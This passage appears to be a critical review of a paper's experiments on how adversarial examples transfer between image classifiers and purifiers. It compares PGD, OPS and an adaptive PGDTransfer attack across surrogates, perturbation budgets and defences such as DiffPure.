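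A smaller budget also makes it harder to exploit a weakness that the models share, so the low rates at 4/255 don't prove that distortion caused the successes at 16/255. PGD's success rate of 6.2% at 16/255 shows that a perturbation of that size isn't enough on its own to fool these targets. Testing random patterns at the same budget would measure the effect of distortion directly.

PGD did far better with an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, averaging 78.5% at 16/255. The two averages include slightly different targets, but on the two targets that differ in architecture from both surrogates, PGD's average still rose from 5.9% to 69.7%. A low transfer rate under PGD can therefore result from a poor surrogate, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the architecture changed too.

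In the third control, adversarial examples rarely transferred between ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 at 4/255. PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images from the ordinary model to the adversarially trained one, and on 5.6% in the other direction. The 5.6% figure is hard to interpret because PGD fooled the adversarially trained surrogate itself on only 32.2% of images.

#### When the attack stops mattering

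When both the surrogate and the target were adversarially trained, PGD and OPS had almost the same average transfer rates at 4/255, 5.8% and 5.9%. The paper takes this as evidence that such networks share weaknesses that even a simple attack can exploit. But both averages are low, and PGD fooled the surrogates about 30% of the time, compared with about 11% for OPS. A larger perturbation budget might reveal a difference in their transfer rates.

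The paper also tested eight purifiers, which filter, compress or otherwise clean an image before a classifier sees it. Ordinary PGD, run on the classifier alone, succeeded on an average of 16% of images across the eight. PGDTransfer, an adaptive version that computes gradients through both a fast diffusion purifier and the classifier, averaged 79%. (The paper's figure of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier.) Against DiffPure, the rate rose from 6.0% to 63.6%. A study that claims purifiers stop transferred examples therefore needs at least one attack whose surrogate includes a purifier.

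The surrogate's purifier also mattered. When a simple averaging filter replaced the diffusion purifier, PGDTransfer succeeded against DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. All these experiments used the same ResNet-50 classifier in the surrogate and the target, so they measure transfer between purifiers, not between complete, independently built systems. Repeating them with a different classifier in each target would show how much of PGDTransfer's success depends on the shared classifier.
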